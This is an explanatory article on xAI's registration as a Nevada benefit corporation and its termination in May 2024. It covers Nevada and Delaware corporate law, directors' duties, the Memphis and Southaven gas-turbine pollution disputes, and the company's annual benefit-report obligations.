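# xAI's Benefit-Corporation Status in Nevada and Its Termination in 2024

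## What a benefit corporation is, and who the parties are

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose founding document commits it to having a positive effect on society and the environment, alongside the returns its owners expect. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, registered as one in Nevada in 2023. It gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, and the change became public only in August 2025. For much of the same period, Musk was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Whether giving up the status was inconsistent with that lawsuit depends largely on what a benefit corporation is, and the term is easy to confuse with several others.

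### The parts of a corporation

A corporation is a legal person separate from the people who own and run it. It can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. In the United States, the states create corporations, and a company can incorporate in a state other than the one where it operates. Under chapter 78 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the state's general corporation law, one or more people form a corporation by signing articles of incorporation and filing them with the Secretary of State. The articles, also known as the charter, list the company's name, its first directors and the number of shares it may issue. They can also restrict what the company does or fix how it divides its profits. Delaware calls the same document a certificate of incorporation.

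Shareholders own the company. Each share usually carries a claim on any money the company pays its owners, and a vote on board members and changes to the charter. A company can also divide its shares into classes with different rights. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Classes matter for xAI because Nevada counts each class's votes on benefit status separately.

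In Nevada, a board of at least one director, rather than the shareholders, runs the company from day to day. Directors need not own any shares. Because they control the company's property, the law requires them to act in good faith, inform themselves before they decide, and act with a view to the company's interests. A director who diverts the company's money to himself wrongs the company, so the claim for compensation belongs to the company, and a neighbour or customer who also suffered from the decision cannot bring it. Since the directors who act for the company may be the ones it needs to sue, shareholders can sometimes sue on its behalf in a derivative suit.

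Nevada law allows the directors of any corporation to consider the interests of employees, the community or society, and it requires the directors of a benefit corporation to do so. Popular accounts often overstate how far the law restricts directors of ordinary corporations. For example, *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023), published by B Lab, the nonprofit that promoted benefit corporation laws across the country, describes traditional corporate law as obliging directors to put shareholder value above everything else.

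### Five things with similar names

The table compares the forms that come up in arguments about xAI and OpenAI. The last row describes a private certificate, which a company can hold in addition to its legal form.

| | Who grants it | Who may take the profits | Who may sue to hold it to its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The state, when the founders file a charter | Shareholders | The corporation, shareholders, and in some cases the state |
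| Nevada benefit corporation | Nevada, when the charter declares the status | Shareholders | The corporation, a director, a holder of at least 2% of a class of shares, and a few others |
| Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) | Delaware, when the charter declares the status | Shareholders | Shareholders who together hold at least 2% of all shares, with a lower bar for some listed companies |
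| Nonprofit corporation with charitable assets | The state, when the founders file a charter | Nobody | Normally the state attorney general |
| B Corp certificate | B Lab, a private body | Whoever may take them under the company's legal form | The certificate adds no right to sue |

An **ordinary corporation** has no benefit status. Its charter can permit any lawful business. Shareholders may make money from dividends or, more often in a young technology company, by selling shares that have risen in value. If the charter restricts the business, a shareholder or the state of Nevada can ask a court to stop the company from violating the restriction.

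A **Nevada benefit corporation** is a corporation whose charter states that it is a benefit corporation under chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes. Its purposes must include general public benefit, meaning "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The company measures that impact against a published standard of social and environmental performance from an independent body. It may also add a specific public benefit to its charter, such as improving human health or advancing knowledge. The general corporation law still applies wherever it does not conflict with chapter 78B, so shares, boards and dividends work as they do in other corporations. Chapter 78B does not limit what shareholders may receive, and it does not provide for an official to check whether a company does any good before it becomes a benefit corporation.

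Only one kind of lawsuit, the benefit enforcement proceeding, can enforce the added duties, and few people may start one. This restriction covers only claims that the company failed to pursue public benefit or broke one of the chapter's special duties. A supplier with an unpaid bill can still sue a benefit corporation as it could any other business. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups 'Benefiting Humanity'* mistakenly took the restriction to cover any claim against the company.

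A **Delaware PBC** is similar to a Nevada benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines it as a for-profit corporation that is meant to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. The main difference is that Delaware requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, whereas Nevada requires every benefit corporation to pursue a general public benefit and makes a specific one optional. Delaware's reporting rule is also lighter, requiring only a statement to shareholders every two years, which the company need not publish. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI's business arm both use the Delaware form.

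B Lab calls the Nevada and Delaware forms essentially the same, and for casual purposes they are, but their names cause confusion. B Lab points out that in New York and California, "public benefit corporation" can refer to quite different bodies, including nonprofits. Chapter 82 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Nonprofit Corporations*, separately defines the term "corporation for public benefit". When Fortune (2025) listed xAI among the public benefit corporations, it applied Delaware's term to a Nevada company, and the closest match to that term in Nevada's statutes belongs to nonprofit law.

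A **nonprofit corporation** may earn a surplus, pay salaries and even own a profitable business, but it has no shareholders to receive the proceeds. Under what lawyers call a charitable trust, anyone who holds assets given for a charitable purpose must use them only for that purpose, and a state attorney general normally enforces this duty. This is why former OpenAI employees and a number of charities took their objections to OpenAI's planned restructuring to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Fortune reported. Delaware does not allow a nonprofit without stock to merge with a PBC.

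The **B Corp certificate** is a private certification that B Lab, founded in 2006, awards to businesses that meet its standards. In 2023 that meant scoring at least 80 points on B Lab's assessment and recertifying every three years. B Lab's *The new B Corp Standards are here, and they mean (better) business* describes later rules, under which every certified company must meet the same minimum requirements. A cooperative or a limited liability company can hold the certificate. Under the 2023 rules, a corporation in a state with a benefit corporation law had to adopt that legal status before it could be certified. Adopting the status does not confer the certificate, so xAI's Nevada filing made it a benefit corporation but not a B Corp.

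People close to these companies also confuse the terms. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post written against Musk's lawsuit, reproduces 2017 remarks in which Musk talked about changing OpenAI from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or a "C-corp". B Corp is a certification, not a legal form, so he presumably meant a benefit corporation. "C-corp" is a tax term that covers most large ordinary corporations.

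### A benefit corporation that pays its investors

Suppose a company in Reno makes cheap water filters, and its charter declares it a benefit corporation. The founders and staff hold 8 million common shares. A venture capital fund pays $20 million for 2 million preferred shares, a separate class with some privileges over the common stock. A few years later the company distributes $10 million of profit, or $1 a share, and the fund receives $2 million. The fund then sells its stake for three times what it paid.

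The company has been a benefit corporation throughout. Its investors made money as they would in any for-profit business, which chapter 78B does not forbid. But the status required the directors to consider the company's effect on society when they decided on the payout. While the fund held the whole preferred class, it was well over the 2% threshold and could have brought a benefit enforcement proceeding if it thought the directors had neglected that duty. An engineer with 80,000 common shares, or 1% of her class, could not have brought one based on those shares alone, and a family that bought a filter could not have brought one either.

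If the company had been a nonprofit, it would have had no shares to sell to the fund. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it would have had to name a specific benefit in its charter, such as clean drinking water. None of this would have required it to apply to B Lab.

xAI was a real case of the same kind, on a much larger scale. The Decoder reported its registration as a for-profit benefit corporation together with its plan to raise at least $1 billion. Gizmodo, relying on reporting by The Information, added that investors in X, Musk's social media company, would own 25% of xAI.

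xAI was never a nonprofit, although it is commonly said to have begun as one and later abandoned that form. Chapter 78B is open to several types of Nevada corporation, including the nonprofit cooperative, but not to the nonprofits of chapter 82. Accounts of xAI's own filing describe a for-profit company. The mistake is understandable when a page such as MIT's *Difference between B-Corp and Public Benefit Corporation (PBC)* presents the PBC as a cross between a for-profit and a nonprofit. That may fairly describe the ambition, but the Delaware statute defines the PBC as a for-profit corporation. The distinction matters to the argument about Musk because benefit status did not turn the money that investors put into xAI into charitable assets.

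### xAI, OpenAI and Musk

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of building "truth seeking" AI, according to Fortune (2026), and its best-known product is the chatbot Grok. After giving up benefit status, xAI acquired X's parent company in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026).

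OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match or outperform people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help pay for research and products, and that a reorganisation in October 2025 made the for-profit a PBC controlled by the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. By June 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

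Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, and donated more than $50 million to it, according to Fortune (2024). He founded xAI, a competitor, after a dispute over control of OpenAI (Ostrovsky, 2026, *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*). His lawsuit to undo OpenAI's conversion failed in May 2026, when a jury found that he had waited too long to sue.

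## What the public filings show

X.AI Corp., the company behind the xAI name, was incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout made from the state's online business portal on 14 April 2023. The printout lists two documents, both from the day of incorporation. They are the articles of incorporation for a for-profit company and the initial list, in which a new Nevada corporation names its officers and directors. The portal gives the company's type as "Domestic Corporation (78)", which refers to chapter 78, the general corporation law.

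These entries look like those of an ordinary corporation, and xAI may well have been one at that point. But the printout isn't proof, because it gives only the title of the articles, and any declaration of benefit status would be in their text. The printout also lists no amendments, so if xAI took on benefit status by changing its articles, it probably did so after 14 April, unless the portal was slow to show a recent filing.

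The printout also gives 31 March 2024 as the due date for xAI's "annual report", which is easy to confuse with the annual benefit report. All Nevada corporations send the state a yearly list of their officers and directors. The annual benefit report is a separate document that only benefit corporations have to produce.

### When the status began

Published accounts disagree about when xAI became a benefit corporation. CNBC, whose report of 25 August 2025 drew public attention to the loss of the status, wrote that xAI had incorporated as one, which would date the status to 9 March 2023.

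The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, gives a different sequence, in which xAI was a standard for-profit company in March 2023 and amended its charter in April to become a benefit corporation. Its source for this is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that published its own account the same day as CNBC.

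A third date comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in December 2023 that xAI was a benefit corporation "according to a late November filing with Nevada". Gizmodo quoted the purpose in that filing, to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". If this filing created the status, xAI had been an ordinary corporation for more than eight months until then.

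| If the status began in | It had lasted, by 9 May 2024 | When Grok appeared in early November 2023, xAI was |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, at incorporation | 14 months | A benefit corporation |
| April 2023, by amendment | A little over a year | A benefit corporation |
| Late November 2023 | Between five and six months | An ordinary corporation |

April is the most likely of these dates. Unlike the other sources, the Future of Life Institute distinguishes the original articles from a later amendment, and its entry links to three documents that are presumably copies of the charter filings. An amendment in the second half of April would also be consistent with the printout. But the institute's account is second-hand, and only the text of the March articles and of each later amendment could confirm the date.

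CNBC's wording is weak evidence for March because journalists often use "incorporated" loosely for whatever legal form a company has at the time. The Information's headline, for example, had xAI "incorporating" as a benefit corporation nine months after the company was formed.

The November filing is harder to reconcile with an April adoption, but does not rule it out. A corporation can amend its articles several times and often files a complete new text when it does, which would include the benefit language whether it was new or seven months old. The Future of Life Institute attributes to the April amendment the same statement of purpose that Gizmodo quoted from the November filing. xAI may have carried the wording over, but the match is weak evidence of this because both repeat Nevada's statutory definition of general public benefit. A company adopting the status for the first time in November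 would probably have used the same words.

xAI also had a practical reason to revise its articles that month, because it was selling shares. Wagner (2023), in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*, described a notice that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, on 5 December 2023. xAI was seeking $1 billion from equity investors and had already raised nearly $135 million. Federal rules require this kind of notice within 15 days of the first sale, so if xAI filed on time, the first sale took place no earlier than 20 November. Investors in a young company usually receive a new class of preferred shares, and the articles have to provide for that class. A late-November filing is therefore what one would expect from the fundraising alone, although this does not show that xAI was already a benefit corporation.

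If the status began in March or April, it was part of the company's design from the start, or nearly so, and it applied while xAI built and released its first product. Giving it up after a year or more would then mean dropping something close to a founding commitment.

If the status began in November, Musk set up xAI and launched Grok without it. The company then adopted it while raising money and dropped it less than six months later, in the same month as a much larger funding round. That timing would make benefit status seem less central to Musk's plans for the company, but it wouldn't show that he adopted it to impress investors or the public. The Information learned of the status from a state filing, which would be an unlikely way to publicize it.

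The date has a more technical consequence too, since it determines how much of 2023 an annual benefit report would have had to cover.

### The end of the status and the $6 billion round

Sources disagree much less about when the status ended. CNBC reported that xAI no longer had benefit status as of 9 May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, a charter amendment terminated the status that month. Together, these accounts put the change on or shortly before 9 May.

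On 26 May, 17 days after the date in CNBC's report, xAI announced that investors would put $6 billion into the company. The investors included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, along with Fidelity Management & Research, Valor Equity Partners, Vy Capital, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia and Kingdom Holding, according to Fortune (2024). xAI said it would use the money to bring its first products to market and speed up its research.

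Musk said the company was worth $18 billion before the investment, and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6B at $24B valuation* (2024) gave its value afterwards as $24 billion. The $6 billion was therefore about a quarter of the company's new value, and six times what xAI had set out to raise in December.

A round of this size takes weeks to negotiate, so xAI was almost certainly talking to investors when it amended its charter. The investors may have asked xAI to become an ordinary corporation, or xAI may have expected them to prefer one. The company's lawyers may also have been rewriting the articles anyway to create the new shares, and found it convenient to remove the status at the same time. Ending the status takes at least two-thirds of the votes of every class of shares, so acting before the new investors received theirs would have meant fewer shareholders to persuade.

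None of this shows that xAI dropped the status to get the money. Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, had attracted large investors with a similar status. Gizmodo put its funding from Google and Amazon at more than $6 billion by the end of 2023, about as much as xAI raised in its May round. The size of xAI's round is therefore a poor explanation by itself. Investors could still have pressured xAI, since they can accept a legal form in one company and object to it in another.

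xAI has not explained why it ended its benefit-corporation status, and it gave CNBC no comment. Correspondence with investors, board minutes or the terms of the share sale might show the reason. The dates show only that the two events were close together.

xAI's later federal filings did not reveal that it had ended its benefit-corporation status. xAI's *Form D* (2024), a notice of another private share sale filed on 5 December 2024, lists X.AI Corp. as a Nevada company with a fiscal year ending on 31 December, which could describe either an ordinary corporation or a benefit corporation. The form asks for the state and general type of entity but has no field for benefit status. To notice the change, someone had to look at the charter documents in Nevada. As late as July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure Mandate* (2025), an earlier edition of the same index, still listed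 xAI as a benefit corporation.

### The merger with X and the sale to SpaceX

xAI's corporate form next changed when it bought X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for selling SpaceX shares to the public, dates xAI's acquisition of X Holdings Corp. to 28 March 2025. CNBC found that the combined company's articles, which bear the same date, did not include benefit status.

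X.AI Corp. ended its benefit-corporation status more than ten months before the March 2025 articles, so they do not mark the point at which xAI gave up its public purpose. The combined company may also have been a different legal entity. The prospectus refers to the business that SpaceX later bought as X.AI Holdings Corp., which suggests a new parent company above the X.AI Corp. of 2023. If the March 2025 articles belonged to that parent, there was no benefit status for them to end.

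SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI. Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported in *'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'* that the purchase came ahead of an expected public share offering, and the prospectus treats it as effective on the same day. By then, xAI had been an ordinary corporation for almost 21 months. Even on the longest estimate of its time as a benefit corporation, xAI spent more of its independent life without that status than with it.

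Musk controlled both companies in each deal, and SpaceX describes the X and xAI mergers as transactions between "entities under common control". Under the accounting rules for such deals, SpaceX restated its past results to include xAI and X. A company that buys from an unrelated owner would normally add the acquired company's results only from the date of the deal. The mergers therefore did not give xAI a new controlling owner who might abandon the founder's commitments.

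SpaceX itself is an ordinary Texas corporation. In its prospectus, dated 3 June 2026, the company proposed to sell 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each, or about $75 billion. It estimated that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the voting power after the sale. The prospectus's introductory account of the mergers gives their dates and accounting treatment but does not mention that xAI was once a benefit corporation.

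xAI ended its benefit-corporation status by amending its charter in May 2024, when it was still a separate company. If xAI had still had that status when SpaceX bought it in 2026, the purchase alone would not have ended the status, because an ordinary corporation can own a benefit corporation.

xAI then began to disappear as a separate business. On 6 May 2026, Musk wrote on X that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would become SpaceXAI, according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). xAI's website published a statement under the new name on the same day. The official renaming followed in July.

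A corporation that dissolves stops existing legally after it pays its debts and distributes any remaining assets. The July renaming does not show whether X.AI Corp. still exists in Nevada, because a business can change its public name while the corporation behind it continues as a subsidiary.

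## The stated purpose and the directors' duty to weigh other interests

Nevada's statute gives a benefit corporation a broad purpose and its directors a list of interests to consider, but leaves the directors largely free to decide what to do afterwards. When xAI registered as a benefit corporation, The Decoder interpreted the status as a stronger commitment, to operate in the best interests of everyone the company dealt with.

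### General public benefit

The "material positive impact" that the press quoted from xAI's filing is only part of the definition of general public benefit. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, the impact must also come from the company's "business and operations", and almost every phrase in the definition is open to dispute.

The chapter does not define "material" or set a numerical threshold for it. Lawyers generally use the word for something large enough to affect a decision, so a token recycling scheme would presumably not qualify.

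"Taken as a whole" allows good and bad effects to offset each other. The words "society and the environment" might otherwise require some good for each, but followed by this phrase they more naturally describe a single total, in which a large benefit to society can make up for damage to the environment. That reading would suit an AI company, since any good a chatbot does is mostly social, while its data centres use a great deal of power.

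The company has to measure its impact against a third-party standard, which puts some limits on the calculation. The standard has to cover workers, customers, the community and the environment. The body that writes it can have no material financial relationship with the company, and industry representatives can hold at most a third of the seats on its governing body. The body must also allow at least 30 days for public comment, and publish its criteria and the weight it gives each one. But the company chooses which standard to use, and chapter 78B sets no minimum score. The chapter also doesn't require a standard designed for AI, so xAI could probably have used a general business standard that did not cover whether a model was safe to release.

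"Business and operations" refers to what the company does to make money. A donation from profits, however large, seems not to count. In xAI's case, the phrase would cover Grok and the electricity supply it depends on.

### Whether xAI named a specific benefit

A company may also add a specific public benefit to its charter. The statute's examples range from serving low-income communities to promoting "the arts, sciences or advancement of knowledge". The last item on the list is any other particular benefit to society or the environment, so a company can choose almost anything. Naming a specific benefit does not release the company from the general one. Adding, changing or deleting a specific benefit takes the same shareholder vote as ending benefit-corporation status.

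xAI is not known to have named one. The Decoder, Gizmodo and the Future of Life Institute all give only the general wording. A specific benefit would have been easy to write, though. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, described xAI as founded "to help accelerate scientific research via AI", in words that MediaPost quoted, and that aim would fit comfortably under the advancement of knowledge. But Toberoff was describing the company a year after it had given up the status, and his description is no evidence of what the charter contained. Only the full text of the 2023 articles would settle the question.

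Chapter 78B lets a company commit to putting a specific public benefit first, but it offers no similar option for the general public benefit. If xAI's charter omitted a specific benefit, the company could not have used this provision to make its directors rank scientific progress, safety or anything else above the other interests they had to consider.

### What directors must consider

Directors of a benefit corporation must consider how any action, or any failure to act, would affect seven things:

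- the shareholders
- the workforce of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers
- customers, as people whom the public benefit should reach
- the community and society, including the places where the company, its subsidiaries or its suppliers have facilities
- the local and global environment
- the company's own short-term and long-term interests
- the company's ability to achieve its public benefit purpose

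Officers, such as the chief executive, have a similar duty when they have discretion over a matter that could materially affect the public benefit.

Shareholders come first on the list of interests directors must consider, but directors need not give priority to any interest unless the company has stated that it will put a specific public benefit first. Suppose a board can either spend $5 million on cleaner equipment or pay the money out as a dividend. It must consider the people who live near the plant as well as the shareholders, but it can then pay the dividend.

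Directors therefore have a duty to consider these interests, but not a duty to achieve public benefit. The company must have the purpose of *creating* public benefit, but the grounds for a benefit enforcement proceeding include only a failure to *pursue* it, so a company that earnestly tries and fails does not appear to have violated the chapter. Neither the company nor its directors owe damages for failing to create public benefit.

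Directors also owe no duty to the people the benefit is supposed to reach. The reason is that nearly everyone could claim to benefit from a positive impact on society and the environment, and a company that owed each of them a duty could be sued over almost any decision. But the rule also means that the directors' failure to consider someone harmed by a decision does not by itself give that person a claim under chapter 78B.

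The duty still requires directors to consider other interests before they act. A board would breach it by approving a polluting plant without asking who lived nearby, but probably not if it asked and then went ahead. Directors can rely in good faith on information from staff and outside experts, so they need not measure the pollution themselves, but they cannot rely on a report they have reason to distrust.

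### What ordinary Nevada directors may already do

After xAI gave up the status, its directors could still have considered every interest on the list, because the general corporation law lets all Nevada directors do so. The law, as published by the Nevada Legislature, also lets them give weight to the interests of "any particular person or group" and does not require them to treat the effect on any one group as the dominant factor. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), a guide for takeover lawyers, calls this provision a constituency statute, the usual name for a law that lets boards consider interests other than those of shareholders.

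Benefit status mainly added a duty to consider other groups and a way to enforce it. Nevada's general corporate law leaves directors free to consider those groups but expressly creates no right to sue over how they use that freedom. Chapter 78B lets a short list of people bring a claim if directors neglect their duty.

Benefit-corporation status did little to widen what xAI's directors were allowed to do, but it made their existing discretion more secure. Directors of an ordinary corporation must act with a view to its interests, so a board that spends heavily on its neighbours would be wise to explain how the company gains, perhaps through goodwill or fewer disputes. Chapter 78B removes most of that difficulty by declaring that creating public benefit *is* in the company's best interests. This would have helped xAI's board only if it wanted to spend money on public benefit against the wishes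 of some shareholders.

### The Memphis turbines

xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, gives the duty a hard test. CNBC reported, in a passage that MediaPost quoted, that xAI began using dozens of natural gas turbines there a month after shedding the status. The turbines generated electricity for Colossus 1, the supercomputer on which the company trained Grok. According to Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from an environmental law group, xAI ran 35 turbines without permits beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. Such turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which irritate the airways and help to form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Silva (2025), in *NAACP launches lawsuit over pollution from Musk's xAI*, noted that Memphis already ranked as an asthma capital of the United States.

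MediaPost concluded that xAI changed its environmental approach after it gave up benefit-corporation status. The timing gives that conclusion some support, but Colossus 1 was the company's first data centre in Memphis, so there was no earlier practice there to compare it with. Because a project of this size takes planning, xAI may also have chosen the turbines before 9 May 2024, while its directors still had the duty. No published account gives the date of that decision.

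If xAI had still been a benefit corporation in June 2024, its directors would have had to consider the neighbourhood around the site and the local air, both of which the statutory list clearly covers. Leasing the turbines from a supplier would not have avoided this, because the list includes places where suppliers have facilities. In practice, the board would have needed at least a rough idea of what the turbines would emit and how close people lived. It would then have had to weigh those effects against the advantage of training Grok sooner.

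A board that asked these questions might have found alternatives, such as waiting for more grid power, running fewer turbines or fitting better pollution controls. xAI used such controls on some turbines at a later site. In November 2025 its consultant told Mississippi's environmental regulator that the smaller turbines there had catalytic equipment to cut nitrogen oxides and that most of the larger ones used purified water to do so.

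But the directors could also have approved the same turbines, reasoning that Grok would do enough good to outweigh the pollution, or that delay would badly damage the company, whose interests are also among those directors must weigh. The duty would not have given the neighbours a veto, but it would have made them harder to overlook, and a reluctant director could have used it to press for answers.

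### Why the neighbours used the Clean Air Act

Chapter 78B would have given the people of south Memphis no claim even if xAI had kept its benefit status. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, lets citizens sue. A court can also determine whether a turbine needed a permit and had one much more easily than whether a company's overall impact on the world was positive. Benefit status would not have affected whether xAI needed a permit.

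On 17 June 2025 the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sent a letter announcing that it intended to sue. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice before a suit, as the NAACP explained. Several reports blurred the difference between the notice and a lawsuit. Silva's headline had the NAACP launching a lawsuit, although the article beneath it described the letter. Local officials had said that an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the NAACP, replied that turbines had no such exemption and that the 364 days had passed anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported.

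The Memphis dispute seems to have ended without a lawsuit. According to the NAACP, xAI removed its unpermitted turbines after the notice and obtained permits for the remaining 15. By the end of that summer, the permitted turbines and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, were supplying Colossus 1. The NAACP eventually sued over a different plant, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

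| | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre supplied | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
| Turbines without permits | As many as 35 | At least 27 |
| Turbines first used | June 2024 | August 2025 |
| Notice of intent to sue | 17 June 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Lawsuit | None apparent | 14 April 2026 |

xAI was an ordinary corporation throughout both disputes.

### The Southaven lawsuit

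xAI planned a permanent power plant at Southaven, and told the state regulator in July 2025 that it would run temporary turbines there until it had an air permit. On 29 July the regulator agreed that the temporary turbines were exempt. It reasoned that they were mobile, because each would stay on a trailer, and temporary, because each would remain for less than 12 months. It also "implored" xAI to keep emissions down, citing the poor air in the county. Earthjustice's letter, which recounts this correspondence, dates the first installations to 1 August. By the end of October the site had 18 turbines, and nine more followed in December.

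The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). They want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines and order the best available pollution controls. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, they estimate that the turbines, which are half a mile from the nearest homes, could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year.

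They are also seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). At that rate, one 30-day violation could cost about $3.7 million. Under chapter 78B, a company that fails to create any public benefit owes no damages.

The federal government then took xAI's side. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and that in July the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed the request. Earthjustice maintains that the EPA itself had ruled that such turbines need permits before they run. The department argued on constitutional grounds, and a win could have weakened citizens' power to enforce the Clean Air Act well beyond Mississippi.

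Judge Debra Brown rejected that attempt on 19 October, letting the government join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department also filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department had the power to end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

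On 30 October Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. xAI had relied on the state regulator's view that the turbines were exempt. Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI this, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under the rules that apply in Mississippi. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits under the Act are unconstitutional.

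xAI has meanwhile tried to pause the case in the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, telling it that the US military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Brown's October rulings did not decide whether xAI broke the law. The turbines may be gone before any court does, because the company has agreed with the state regulator to remove them all by July 2027, as Webull reported. It is replacing them with a permanent plant of 41 turbines, for which it received a Clean Air Act permit in March 2026.

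## The annual report and who could have enforced the duties

Chapter 78B relies on annual reports and lawsuits to hold a company to its duties. The company writes the reports itself, and only its shareholders or directors can sue, not its neighbours or customers. xAI held benefit status so briefly that it probably owed only one report.

### What the report must contain

Under Nevada's chapter 78B, the annual benefit report begins with a narrative describing how the company pursued general public benefit during the year, how much it created, and what hindered it. The narrative must also cover any specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The company must explain how it chose its third-party standard and disclose any connection between the organization that set the standard and its own directors, officers or main owners. xAI's report for 2023 would have had to describe, among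 other things, the public benefit from Grok in the two months after its release.

The company then assesses its overall social and environmental performance against the standard, which is written by an outside body. It has to apply the standard the same way each year or explain the change, but nobody outside the company needs to audit or certify the result. B Lab, for example, offers a free reporting tool but does not oversee the companies that use it. The Decoder wrongly reported that Nevada required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year.

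Finally, the board must state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit purpose and, if so, describe how. A board satisfied with its own performance can do this in a sentence, but a board with doubts must either sign a statement it does not believe or admit a failure to shareholders, some of whom could sue over it.

The company must send the report to every shareholder within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year, or at the same time as any other annual report it sends them. It must also post the report on its website, but it can leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. An AI company could probably use that exception to withhold a good deal, including details of how it trains its models. As a Delaware company, Anthropic has no duty to post its report, but it put its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) online.

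Nevada does not require benefit corporations to file the annual report with a government office. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, listed it among the majority of states without that requirement. Officials therefore have no list of reports to check, and a missing report can easily go unnoticed.

### A deadline ten days before the end

xAI's notice of a share sale in December 2024 gave its fiscal year as ending on 31 December. Companies can change their fiscal year, but there is no sign that xAI had done so, and its first reporting year therefore probably ended on 31 December 2023. Because 2024 was a leap year, the 120 days ran out on 29 April. That was ten days before 9 May, the date by which CNBC found that the status had gone. As xAI apparently amended its charter in May, it was still a benefit corporation when the deadline passed.

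MediaPost described benefit-corporation status as committing xAI to regular reports on its progress, but xAI became an ordinary corporation almost a year before its second report, for 2024, would have been due on 30 April 2025. Chapter 78B has no provision for a final report on part of a year, so xAI apparently never had to report on the first months of 2024.

The first report would have covered at least eight months if xAI adopted the status in March or April 2023, but only about five weeks if it did so in late November. The chapter makes no exception for a short first year or for a company that has earned little money so far.

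Under the alternative deadline, if xAI planned to send its shareholders some other annual report in June 2024, it could argue that the benefit report was not due until then, by which time it no longer owed one. On that reading, xAI might never have missed a deadline. The chapter does not define "any other annual report", and xAI has not disclosed what it sent to shareholders.

CNBC also reported that xAI had delivered no benefit reports. The company owed at most one, so the plural wrongly suggests repeated neglect. The finding covers two duties, sending a report to shareholders and publishing it on the company's website. Anyone could check the website, but only xAI and its shareholders would know what it had sent them privately. If xAI posted nothing, it may still have sent its investors a report, but it would have broken the duty to publish.

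An ordinary corporation has no duty to keep old benefit reports online, so not finding one on xAI's website in August 2025 would be weak evidence about whether one was there in April 2024. Archived copies of the site from the spring of 2024 would be better evidence, and a shareholder's account would be better still.

xAI ended its benefit-corporation status in May, shortly after the 29 April reporting deadline. This spared it later reports but did not cancel the one already due. A company that wanted to avoid reporting would have done better to end the status before the deadline.

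### How often benefit corporations report

If xAI did skip its report, it did what most early benefit corporations had done. In July 2014, Murray looked for reports from every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. There were 123, of which 23 had dissolved, merged or become inactive. Of the remaining 100, only eight had a report. Murray had expected 30% to 60% to have one.

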